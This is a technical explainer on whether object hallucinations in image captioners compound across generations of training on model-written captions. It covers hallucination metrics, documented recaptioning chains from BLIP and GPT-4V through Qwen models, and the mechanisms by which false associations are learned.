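# Do captioner hallucinations compound when models are trained on model-written captions?

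## Captioners, hallucinations and how they are counted

An image captioner is a model that writes descriptions of images, and captioners sometimes name things that are not in the picture. For example, a captioner might write that a fork lies beside the plate in a photograph of a table laid with plates and glasses but no cutlery. The photograph and its caption then go into the training set of the next captioner, which writes training captions for a third, and so on. After five such rounds, how often does "fork" appear in captions of tables without forks?

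Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) report in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* that a captioner described a meal as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when the picture held no fork. Developers now train both captioners and image generators on model-written captions. It is less clear whether the errors in those captions merely pass from one model to the next, level off or grow. Few researchers have repeated this training for several rounds, their results disagree, and they did not all count the same thing.

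### Where the captions come from

Captioners today are usually vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of building one. Developers first train an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and a language model, each on its own kind of data. They then join the two and train on image-caption pairs until the language model can write a fitting caption for a given picture. Finally, they tune the result on questions and instructions about images.

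In the captioning stage, the model receives an image and the beginning of its caption, and training raises the probability of the caption's next word, such as "fork". No step checks that word against the image.

The captions originally came from the web, mostly as alt text, which is the text people attach to an image on a page. Alt text is often a poor description of the image. It may contain only a product number, a photographer's name or the name of a restaurant. Paying people to write full descriptions of many millions of images would be very expensive, so developers turned to recaptioning, which means replacing or supplementing the original captions with captions written by a model. The new captions are usually longer and describe far more of the picture, but they also include the captioner's mistakes.

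### Slips, associations and what a loop can do to them

A hallucination is a statement in a caption about an object, attribute or relation that the image does not show. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) gives the usual division into these three types. Mentioning a fork that isn't in the image is an object hallucination. Calling a white tablecloth red, or counting three glasses where there are two, is an attribute hallucination. Placing a real fork on the wrong side of the plate, or saying that two people are touching when they are standing apart, is a relation hallucination. Most measurement deals with objects, because people can usually tell whether an object is in the image.

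When models are trained on model-written captions, it matters a great deal whether an error is random or systematic. A captioner that mistakes tongs for a fork in one badly lit photograph adds a single wrong caption among millions. But if it regularly mentions a fork when captioning laid tables without forks, the next model is trained on the same mistake hundreds or thousands of times, always in the same setting.

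In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) looked for systematic errors of this kind. For each of 380 kinds of object, they asked three VLMs whether the object was in an image, and searched a web-scale collection for images where the model said yes but a separate object detector did not detect it. They then checked whether similar images produced the same false answer. They found more than 19,000 clusters of such images, containing over 950,000 images in total. PaliGemma, one of the models, reported ptarmigans on mountainsides that had none and leopards in pictures of beads. The models were answering direct questions, so the figures don't measure how often these errors would appear in freely written captions, but they do make it hard to treat hallucination as mere noise.

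A generation is one round of a loop in which a model writes data and the next model trains on it. Three things can happen to an error between generations, and people often use the word "compounding" without distinguishing them.

Inheritance means that a later model repeats an error because its training captions contained that error. Suppose 10% of the training captions for images of tables set without forks mention a fork, and the model trained on them also mentions a fork for 10% of such images. If an otherwise identical model trained on correct captions mentions a fork for 2% of them, then eight of the ten percentage points are inherited.

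Accumulation means that the total error rate rises because each generation adds new errors to the ones it inherits. If 5% of the object mentions in the training captions are false, and each new model repeats all the inherited errors and adds new ones in another 2% of mentions, the total is 7% after one generation and 9% after two.

Amplification means that a particular error is more frequent in a model's output than in the captions it was trained on. For example, "fork" might appear in 10% of the training captions for tables without forks, and in 15% of the new model's captions for such tables. If every generation multiplied the share by 1.5, it would rise from 10% to 76% in five rounds. With perfect inheritance, it would stay at 10%. The multiplier may not be constant, and one below 1 would make the error less common.

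Researchers also set up the rounds differently. In a real-image loop, each generation of the model rewrites the captions for a fixed set of real images. In a generated-image loop, an image generator's outputs are captioned and used for further training. A relay alternates between captioning and image generation with no training in between, so it can show how a description drifts but not what a model learns from the drift.

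Generated images complicate error counts because a generator will draw what the caption mentions, even if the captioner invented it. Shi, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, fed captions to an image generator to reveal their errors. In one example, a VLM added several birds to its caption of a photograph of an airplane over water, and the generated picture contained birds. A second captioner that mentions birds in the generated picture makes no error when scored against that picture, but its caption is still wrong when compared with the original photograph.

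A related problem is model collapse, in which models degrade when trained repeatedly on earlier models' output. In its classic form, rare cases disappear first, so a captioner might stop using the term "oyster fork" and use the more common "dinner fork" more often.

### Counting false objects

The standard count comes from Rohrbach and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018 under the name CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has a per-object and a per-caption version:

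$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of all objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{number of all captions}}$$

Suppose one caption names a dining table, a cup, a bowl and a fork, and all but the fork are in the image. Another names a dog and a ball, and both are in its image. The per-object hallucination rate is one in six, or 17%, and the per-caption rate is one in two, or 50%.

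To compute this, Rohrbach and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked objects of 80 types. A program looks up each word of a caption in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person", with an exception so that "hot dog" does not count as "dog". It then checks the result against both the object labels and the captions that people wrote for the same image. Using either source alone overcounted hallucinations. For instance, people call many things a table that the labels don't list as a "dining table", and their captions leave out much of what is in view. In the main test, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the captioner. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of the hallucinated objects.

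CHAIR has gaps that matter more now than they did in 2018. It doesn't cover attributes, relations or any object outside the 80 types. The word list also works poorly on long descriptions. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) points out that object words in them may describe a decoration, or even an absence. A captioner that correctly writes "there are no forks on the table" would be counted as hallucinating a fork.

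The labels are also incomplete. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that the original labels missed 13.1% of the objects in a check of 600 COCO images. The effect on CHAIR is probably smaller than that figure suggests, because CHAIR depends only on whether an image contains at least one object of a given type, and many of the missing labels were for additional objects of the same type, such as a tenth carrot or a fortieth book.

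### Asking, comparing and scoring similarity

Li and colleagues proposed a different test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks the model yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" instead of having it write a caption. They took 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks them at random, the popular version uses the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses the objects that most often appear together with those in the image. For example, the adversarial version might ask about a fork when the image shows a laid table without one. Each version has 3,000 questions.

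That balance was necessary. On the adversarial questions, the early VLM LLaVA found 99.87% of the objects that were present by answering yes 99.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 50.77%, about the same as random guessing.

POPE asks yes/no questions, so it may not measure captioning. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing two models' answers with their captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no about 1,445 objects, and only five of those appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP answered no about 1,303, and none appeared. The agreement is good, but both models date from 2023. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that POPE scores barely distinguished models that differed in detailed captioning.

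The answer key has errors too. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 images. They found that 9.3% of the official "yes" answers should have been "no" and 1.7% of the official "no" answers should have been "yes", and they set further cases aside as ambiguous. With the corrected key, the model that had ranked first of 17 on average fell to tenth. Many models also answered more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, which leaves little room to see an improvement. The method of reading a model's answer can also vary. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four methods, one of which searches the model's text for the word "yes" or "no". Anyone who compares generations with POPE should at least keep the key and the reading method fixed, and be cautious about drawing conclusions from a difference of one or two points.

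People can judge the captions directly. Cheng and colleagues first asked annotators to grade detailed captions from 1 to 5, but the grades agreed poorly, so they asked which of two captions was better. They collected 6,522 of these judgments, which took an average of 142 seconds each. When two annotators judged the same pair, they agreed 78.2% of the time. Annotators had instructions to penalize hallucinations strictly, but also to favor captions that covered more of the picture. The judgments are therefore a reasonable measure of overall quality but not much use for counting hallucinations, because a detailed caption with one invented object can beat a sparse caption without it.

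The cheapest measure is the CLIP score. CLIP is a model that turns an image and a text each into a list of numbers, a vector, and its training on 400 million web pairs pulled the vectors of matching images and texts together. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, rate a caption by the cosine of the angle between its vector $c$ and the image's vector $v$:

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

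A test of CLIPScore's sensitivity to hallucination used 32,000 images, each with a correct caption and a copy with one noun phrase swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore was higher for the correct caption in 87.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

That is a decent result for short captions that differ in one prominent noun, but it doesn't carry over to long ones. CLIP's text window holds 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), as *β-CLIP* (2025) notes, and a detailed caption can easily be longer. Cheng and colleagues found that CLIPScore failed entirely on detailed captions. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) warns against relying on the score alone when errors are subtle and infrequent, as one false fork in a hundred words would be. A low score also doesn't show whether the caption was false or merely sparse. A steady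 CLIP score over five generations is therefore weak evidence that no false association grew.

### Longer captions look worse

Recaptioning usually makes captions longer, and length alone moves the per-caption count. If each object mention is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, a caption that names $n$ objects contains at least one error with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

At an error rate of 5% per object, 18.5% of captions naming four objects contain an error, compared with 46% of captions naming twelve. A researcher who tracked only the per-caption rate while captions grew from four objects to twelve would report that hallucination had more than doubled, even though the error rate per object had not changed.

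Real captioners do worse than this arithmetic, because the per-object rate can rise as well. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, and Li and colleagues each asked the same models for captions in different words:

| Captioner | Request | CHAIR per object | CHAIR per caption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
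| LLaVA | short caption | 10.5% | 32.7% | Li and colleagues |
| LLaVA | brief description | 18.8% | 62.7% | Li and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP | short caption | 2.43% | 3.13% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP | detailed description | 27.01% | 60.91% | Nguyen and colleagues |

LLaVA's captions grew from 64 words to 91 on average. Length alone cannot plausibly explain why 61% of InstructBLIP's longer captions contain an error. At an error rate of 2.43% per object, even a caption naming twelve objects would contain an error only about 26% of the time, so each object named in the longer captions is more likely to be wrong. By contrast, Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious correlation between length and hallucination in the nine-word captions of 2018.

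Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Given the same request for a short caption, mPLUG-Owl, another VLM, hallucinated in 25.4% of captions according to Li and colleagues and in 60.55% according to Nguyen and colleagues.

Conversely, a captioner can lower its CHAIR by naming fewer objects. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a correction method called VTI lowered the per-caption rate from 53% to 36% while shortening the captions by 18%, but the per-object rate did not improve. A captioner can also do well on the per-object rate by naming only the safest objects, so Nguyen and colleagues also report coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. When they told InstructBLIP in the prompt to avoid hallucinating, the per-caption rate fell from 59.1% to 45.1%, and coverage fell from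 71.3% to 63.1%.

*Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts hallucinated objects per 100 tokens instead. This removes most of the advantage of short captions, though a captioner that pads its sentences with adjectives would score better. For a loop, it makes sense to report the per-object rate, coverage and length together, and to use the same request in every generation.

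### One association inside an average

Even a perfectly measured per-object hallucination rate could miss the growth of a specific error, such as adding forks to laid tables. Suppose a captioner describes 10,000 images and names ten objects in each, and 5,000 of those 100,000 mentions are false, a rate of 5%. Two hundred of the images show laid tables without forks, and the captioner adds a fork to 20 of them. Five generations later, it adds a fork to 120 of them. The fork error has risen from 10% to 60% of the images where it can occur, but the extra 100 errors raise the overall rate only from 5% to 5.1%. If random errors elsewhere fell by 500 over the same period, the overall rate would drop to 4.6%, and a paper could truthfully report that hallucination declined.

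To track the association between laid tables and forks, a researcher needs a fixed set of images of laid tables that people have confirmed contain no fork. These images must be kept out of training and captioned by every generation of the captioner. The researcher also needs a second set, of tables with forks, to detect a captioner that avoids the error by never writing "fork". Existing benchmarks offer little data for this purpose. COCO's validation set has only 215 labelled forks, or 205 after the relabelling in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, and several of them may lie on one table. Each version of POPE has 1,500 questions about absent objects, an average of about 19 for each of the 80 object types.

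Small image sets are not enough to detect a modest rise in hallucinations between generations. Suppose the share of captions that mention a fork rises from 10% to 15% on 200 images of tables without forks. The difference is only about one and a half times its standard error (treating the two generations as independent samples), so chance could easily produce it. With 1,000 images, the same difference is more than three times its standard error.

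The researcher must also count "fork" in the training captions for the same kind of table at every generation, because measuring amplification requires comparing a model's output with its training data. A single chain of five models is weak evidence that an association grew, since two training runs on identical data can differ. Several chains would be better, along with a control chain that trains on human-checked captions throughout.

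## Where one model's captions train the next

Captioners train on other captioners' output outside the laboratory, and at least one documented chain is four models long. A single paper rarely describes the whole chain. Developers usually name the captioner they used, but readers need a second paper, and often a third, to find out which captions that captioner was trained on.

When a new captioner describes an old image, an error in the old caption can survive only if the new captioner trained on captions of that kind or reads the old caption while writing the new one. Otherwise, a false "fork" in the caption for a picture of a laid table disappears when that caption is replaced.

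### From BLIP to 1.3 billion captions

Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, created Recap-DataComp-1B by using a captioner to write a new caption for every image in DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion images and their web texts. The captioner followed the recipe of LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, with LLaMA-3 as its language model. Its training began with 558,000 image-text pairs, which the paper describes only as filtered from three web collections. *ShareGPT4V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the same pairs and says their captions were written by BLIP, a captioner from 2022. BLIP's captions therefore helped train the captioner that produced Recap-DataComp-1B, whose 1.3 billion captions were then available to train later models.

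BLIP's captions probably had little influence on the new captioner. Training on the 558,000 pairs changed only the layers connecting the image encoder to the language model. The language model changed in the next stage, which used 665,000 instructions and answers about images. These included 23,000 long descriptions that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the images. It worked from human captions and the positions of labelled objects, and supplied the other details itself. Chen and colleagues regard errors in such descriptions as inevitable. If the new captioner tended to mention forks that weren't on the table, it more likely learned this from GPT-4's descriptions than from BLIP's captions, which average only 54 characters.

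The new captions affected the models trained on them much more directly. They average 49 words, and the original texts average 10. Li, Tu and colleagues kept both and tried different mixtures. For CLIP models, the new captions were useful only in a mixture. The models classified photographs with 69.7% accuracy when trained on the original texts alone and 36.0% when trained on the new captions alone, while a mixture made them better at matching images to captions. In most later CLIP experiments, the team used the original text 80% of the time.

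Image generators benefited far more. GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM of 2023, rated how well generated images matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.40 for a generator trained on the original alt text and 2.53 for one trained only on the new captions, which gives developers a good reason to drop the alt text. However, the same captioner wrote both the test prompts and the training captions. If it hallucinated a fork in a prompt and the generator drew one, the image would count as a success.

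In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of 1,000 of the new captions and found that only 29.7% were free of hallucination. Of the visual details, 24.9% were false. Each caption had about seven details, so nearly two were false on average.

### From GPT-4V to an image generator

A second chain begins with GPT-4V. Chen and colleagues had it describe about 100,000 images and trained a captioner, Share-Captioner, on those descriptions. Share-Captioner then described 1.2 million images, including the 558,000 that BLIP had captioned. They pretrained a third model, ShareGPT4V-7B, on those 1.2 million captions, with no alt text mixed in. To fine-tune it, they used LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples but replaced the 23,000 long GPT-4 descriptions (3.5% of the total) with captions from GPT-4V.

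Ten volunteers who compared captions for 100 images found Share-Captioner's about as good as those of its teacher, GPT-4V. They preferred GPT-4V's in 38.2% of cases and Share-Captioner's in 35.3%, and found the rest comparable. These preferences can't show whether the two models invented the same objects. Replacing BLIP's captions did help the next model, though. With the same images and training procedure, its accuracy on MMBench, a test of visual questions, rose from 66.2% to 68.3%.

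*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 103.8 million images captioned using four models: ShareGPT4V-7B, Florence-2-Large, InternVL3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter image generator on this dataset alone. A tendency in GPT-4V's captions could therefore have passed through Share-Captioner and ShareGPT4V-7B into the generator, although captions from the other three models would have diluted it.

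In MONET, a caption error can also turn into an image. About 13.8 million of its images, or 13%, come from three image generators. The prompts came partly from the new captions and partly from an open collection, and a language model expanded them. If a captioner mentions a fork that isn't in the picture, and a generator draws one from the resulting prompt, the dataset ends up with slightly too many laid tables that have forks. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that the generated images may reflect the underlying models' hallucinations, and that using several models only partly solves this.

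### Qwen models as captioners for their successors

Alibaba's Qwen models are the clearest case of one release writing captions for the next. Their first VLM was already trained partly on synthetic captions. *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.4 billion image-text pairs for the first stage of pretraining. About 300 million of these, or 21%, came from LAION-COCO, a set of model-written captions for web images. Most of the other pairs used ordinary web text. The second stage did not use LAION-COCO.

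When synthetic captions make up 21% of the total, their errors are less frequent in the combined set. Suppose the synthetic captions mention a fork for 10% of tables without forks, the other captions never do, and such tables are equally common in both groups. The error then appears in about 2% of the combined captions for those tables.

Two years later, the developers used their own captioner. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how they collected recent image-text pairs from the web and rewrote the texts with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B fine-tuned for recaptioning, so one release's captions helped train its successor. The captioner also read the text that came with each image, so it could include a name or place that the image alone would not reveal, but it could also copy a false statement. It is unclear from the reports on Qwen-VL and Qwen3-VL whether the releases between them,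 Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, also trained on a predecessor's captions.

Qwen3-VL was soon used to write captions for training other models. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) used its 4-billion-parameter version, and no alt text, to caption 100 million training images from Flickr and Wikimedia, then trained a first image generator on the result. This created another chain, in which Qwen2.5-VL wrote captions for Qwen3-VL, which wrote captions for a generator. The prompts for testing generators on GPIC also come from Qwen3-VL. The main score compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so it would not reveal whether a particular prompt mentioned an object missing from its original photograph.

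*Mage-VL* (2026) trained a VLM on captions from another VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B. Before the large run, the paper used GPT-5 to score sample captions and used the scores to improve the captioner's instructions. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes a similar use of Qwen3-VL-8B for the image generator JoyAI-Image.

Developers also use captions from the older Qwen2.5-VL. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a VLM whose developers kept web pairs in which image and text matched closely, and recaptioned poorer ones with several models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) reports recaptioning natural and synthetic images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was instructed not to "imagine, hallucinate or hint at" anything absent from the picture. As the previous section described, a similar instruction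 to InstructBLIP reduced its errors but left many in place.

So an error can spread to several models at once, as well as from one model to the next. If one Qwen release regularly mentions absent forks when it captions laid tables, VLMs and image generators from different developers may learn the same error. Someone who later mixed captions from those VLMs might mistake them for independent sources.

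### Generated images and machine-written alt text on the web

Developers in the chains above chose to use model-written captions, but such captions can also enter a dataset without anyone choosing them. Some social networks and office programs generate alt text when the user writes none, and a web crawler stores it in the same field as human-written text. The crawler also collects generated images that people have posted, often without labeling them as generated. A dataset that a developer believes contains only real photographs and human alt text may therefore include generated images and model-written captions.

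The papers on the datasets above report no measurement of how much of the data has either kind of contamination. The percentages they give cover material that developers added on purpose, such as the generated images that make up 13% of MONET. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists about 5% of its image generator's data as synthetic, meaning images made by rendering text in a controlled way. The team excluded pictures by other AI models from this category because of the risk of artifacts and hallucinations, so the 5% does not estimate how many generated pictures arrived with the ordinary web data.

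The age of a crawl roughly indicates how much machine-made content it contains. LAION-5B, the source of many open datasets, dates from 2022, when image generators were only starting to reach the public, so generated images should be rare in it. Machine-written alt text is older and could be more common. Recent crawls, including the source of Qwen3-VL's web pairs, are likely to contain more of both. Qwen3-VL's recaptioner also read the text that accompanied each image, so if machine-written alt text mentioned a fork that wasn't in the image, the new caption could repeat the error.

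Restricting where images come from only partly keeps out generated ones. GPIC's images come from two sites with known licences, but people can upload generated pictures to those sites. The filters that Chandrasegaran and colleagues describe remove images for their size, poor quality, unsafe content or duplication, so a sharp, harmless generated picture of a laid table would pass all of them.

### How these chains differ from a laboratory loop

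In the simplest laboratory loop, each model trains on captions written by its predecessor, a model of the same kind, and nothing else changes. Real chains differ in ways that mostly counteract the growth of errors. The biggest difference is that the captioner usually improves.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, measured this improvement. They released new captions by a Qwen3.5 model for about 490 million images, some of which had earlier captions from BLIP-2 or Florence-2. To compare them with older captions, they took the first 64 words of each caption, had a language model split them into single claims, and had two VLMs judge each claim against the image. One judge was a larger Qwen3.5 model and the other was Gemma 4, from a different family. For images from DataComp, the shares of unsupported claims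 were as follows:

| Captioner | Instruction | Qwen judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with LLaMA-3 (Recap-DataComp-1B) | "as descriptive as possible" | 17.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | the same | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | describe the image in the order of a user's prompt | 3.5% | 8.1% |

The first two rows use the same instruction, so most of the difference must come from the captioner. The Qwen judge's scores may be biased toward a captioner of its own family, but the improvement was also large with the Gemma judge. People also checked claims from the new captions in a small sample from another dataset. In 111 judgments, they never gave a clear "no", but they were uncertain in about a fifth.

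A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors per image. The captions that Oh and colleagues released for DataComp average 176 words, compared with 51 for the old ones, and the audit covered only the first 64. If claims and errors were equally frequent throughout, a whole new caption would contain about 1.4 unsupported claims according to the Qwen judge and 3.1 according to the Gemma judge, compared with 1.8 and 2.3 for an old caption. The estimates for the new captions are probably somewhat high, because claims become less frequent as a caption goes on. Still, training on the new captions may expose a model to as many false statements per image as before, along with many more true ones.

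Real datasets also mix captions from several sources. Qwen-Image's developers divided billions of image-text pairs into three groups: original web texts, captions by a Qwen VLM, and combinations of the two. They kept the web texts partly because these contain names of plants and cartoon characters that a captioner may not know. Aubin and colleagues trained five generators on the same photographs, four with one captioner each and one with a random mix of all four. The mix produced images that matched varied prompts better, but the images' overall statistics were further from those of real photographs than when a generator was trained on ShareGPT4V's captions alone. Neither measure counts invented objects. In principle, mixing captioners makes an invented object rarer in the training captions only if some of the captioners don't add it.

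People usually contribute again at some point, most often in fine-tuning. After the first stage, Qwen-VL's developers trained it on public collections of questions and answers about images, and they wrote some of the later dialogues by hand. Zhang and colleagues instead used people at the start, to correct the obvious errors in detailed captions written by GPT-4o. They trained a captioner based on Qwen2-VL-7B on the corrected captions, trained it further to prefer captions without hallucinations, and then used it to caption 100 million images. The share of captions free of hallucination on a test set rose from 48.3% to 77.9%.

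Fine-tuning data doesn't come only from people, however. Bai and colleagues note that the dialogue data for Qwen-VL came mainly from captions or from language models, and Qwen3-VL's final training included learning from stronger models. Fine-tuning may therefore introduce another model's errors even as human data corrects earlier ones. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) came closer to the laboratory design in *VILA²*, where they had a model recaption its own pretraining images over several rounds.

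### What developers do not disclose

GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote captions for the datasets above, but their developers have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how many generations of model-written captions preceded them. Any count of generations in these chains is therefore a minimum. For example, if GPT-4V was trained on model-written captions, the chain that runs through it to the MONET generator includes more than four models.

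Descriptions of open models' caption data also leave out details. The description of Qwen3-VL's caption data doesn't give the number of images or the share that kept their original text. *CogVLM2* (2024) lists an in-house set of recaptioned web images called CLAY-1B among its training data. Aubin and colleagues later used CogVLM2 as a captioner in their test of mixtures, so a published experiment already depends indirectly on captions that outsiders cannot inspect. In describing pretraining data, *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) mentions synthetic sources and large-scale recaptioning in Chinese and English but does not name the captioner.

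Recap-DataComp-1B is public, so a researcher can compare the errors in its captions with the errors made by a model trained on them. Outsiders can measure only the output of Qwen3-VL, so they cannot tell whether the model inherited an error from its training captions or amplified it.

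## How a false caption teaches a false association

Suppose a captioner mentions a fork when describing an image of a table set without cutlery, and a second captioner trains on that caption. How often the error recurs depends largely on why the first captioner wrote "fork".

### Why the captioner wrote "fork"

Forks usually lie beside plates, and the first captioner's training data reflected that. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) identifies such co-occurrence as a cause of hallucination, along with the high frequency of some objects in the training data. It also suggests that objects already named in a caption can lead the captioner to name others that aren't in the image.

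Co-occurrence shows up in the scores a VLM gives to possible next words. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, looked at these scores for a picture of a person, a bed and a remote control. "TV" and "laptop" scored high among objects that were not in the picture, presumably because remote controls often appear with them.

The same team took 500 COCO images that the models had seen in training, covered one object in each with a black patch, and asked the models whether that object was in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered no for only 49% of the covered objects. The smallest Qwen2-VL model was correct for 94.2% and the largest for 64.2%, so greater size did not prevent the error. The test is a little unfair, since a person might also guess that a black patch beside a plate covered a fork. But simple classifiers that used a model's internal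 states detected that the object was missing about 95% of the time, while the model's own answers were right about 81% of the time, so the internal states contained some information that the model didn't use in its answers.

Hallucinated words also depend less on the picture. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed a VLM's next-word probabilities with and without the image. On average, the image changed the probabilities less at hallucinated objects than at real ones. This suggests that the model wrote "fork" mainly because the word fitted the sentence.

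Hallucinations also depend on how the model processes the image, not just on language habits. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports that when noise was added to images, LLaVA-1.5 mostly stopped naming the objects it had hallucinated before and named new ones. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found something similar inside five newer VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B. In each model, components that normally carry evidence from the image towards the right answer tended to favor the wrong answer when the model hallucinated. These newer models still wrongly answered yes to between 12.6% and 15.9% of POPE's adversarial questions about absent objects.

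Errors also become more common as a caption goes on. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, analyzed 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions of COCO images. They split the captions into 4,989 claims, each roughly a sentence, and counted false objects by position:

| Position of the claim | Object mentions that were false | Object-naming claims with a false object |
|---|---|---|
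| First | 4.12% | 6.67% |
| Second | 6.81% | 10.47% |
| Third | 9.74% | 13.60% |
| Fourth or later | 17.92% | 19.90% |

The usual explanation is that the model relies more on its own text and less on the image as the text grows. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a captioner probably names the large, obvious objects first and leaves the small and doubtful ones for later. The captions also average only 3.3 claims, so captions with a fourth claim may describe more cluttered pictures.

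*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that earlier text affects later text, because it tests an intervention. Removing hallucinated objects from the second sentence of a caption before the model continued led to fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones in later sentences. A false "fork" in the second sentence may therefore lead to a false "knife" in the third, and the next captioner trains on both.

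### What the training loss rewards

The second captioner receives the image $I$, an instruction $x$ and the caption's words $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Its training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid I, x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the caption's actual next word. At the word "fork", a model that gives it a probability of 2% incurs a loss of 3.9 (using natural logarithms). At 10%, the loss is 2.3. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss, so it raises the probability of "fork".

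The training loss doesn't depend on whether a caption matches the picture. If a caption wrongly mentions a fork, a model that correctly gives "fork" a low probability incurs a higher loss than one that gives it a high probability. Preference training does penalize false statements, but it is a separate step with a different loss. Zhang and colleagues used it to make their captioner favor captions without hallucinations.

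Although there is no fork in the image, the model can still predict "fork" from the plates, glasses and tablecloth in the image and from the preceding words "beside the plate is a". Training therefore strengthens the connection between those clues and "fork".

One caption changes a large model very little, but thousands of similar captions add up. If a share $q$ of the captions mention a fork at this point, for tables that look alike to the model, then a model that gives "fork" the probability $p$ has an average loss of

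$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest when $p = q$. If the first captioner mentioned a fork for 10% of these tables, the second minimizes its loss by giving "fork" a probability of 10%. When it then samples words according to their probabilities, it mentions a fork for 10% of such tables. This inheritance requires no fault in the training, since the model has learned exactly what its captions contained. A captioner that always picks the most probable word may behave quite differently, which matters when the relabelling is repeated.

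Different images can look alike to the model, so a captioner can add errors of its own to those it inherits from its training captions. For example, a captioner might train on images of 500 tables with forks and 500 without, all captioned correctly, but have an image encoder that blurs anything as thin as a fork. It can't tell the two groups apart, so the best it can do is give "fork" a probability of about 50% for every table. It will then hallucinate forks on about half of the tables without them, although no training caption mentioned a fork that wasn't there.

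### Random and systematic errors

Two captioners with the same hallucination rate can teach a model very different things. Suppose each describes 1,000 images of laid tables without forks and adds one invented object to 100 of the captions, a per-caption hallucination rate of 10%. The first picks the object at random from 1,000 kinds, so it rarely repeats one. The second always picks "fork", so its captions pair a forkless table with the word "fork" 100 times.

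In the first captioner's data, "fork" appears in about 0.01% of captions for these tables, so the next model learns almost no association between the two. In the second captioner's data, it appears in 10%. Collecting a million captions instead of a thousand does not change either percentage. With more data, the next model is less likely to learn a false association from a few accidental forks, but it learns the second captioner's systematic error more precisely.

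Random errors can persist if the model samples words according to their probabilities. A thousand false objects with a probability of 0.01% each add up to 10%, so the model could keep inventing objects at the old rate, though different ones each time. If it strongly favors the most probable words, nearly all of these errors disappear, because each false object is so improbable. A systematic error can survive even then if it is concentrated in a recognizable kind of scene. For example, a false "fork" might appear in 10% of captions for all laid tables but 60% of captions for those with folded napkins, so for tables with napkins, a caption with the false fork is more probable than one without it.

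Real captioners' errors fall somewhere between fully systematic and fully random. Co-occurrence makes them more systematic, and the image clusters that Augustin and colleagues found are further evidence that errors recur. Changes in lighting, cropping and wording add randomness. A dataset's average hallucination rate doesn't show how much of the error is systematic and how much is random.

### Training VLMs on cleaner captions

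The most direct test is to train the same model twice, once on captions with many hallucinations and once on a cleaned version. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *HalluciDoctor* with LLaVA's 158,000 instruction examples, which GPT-4 wrote without seeing the images. In 28.1% of the sentences, an object detector found no match in the image for an object the sentence named.

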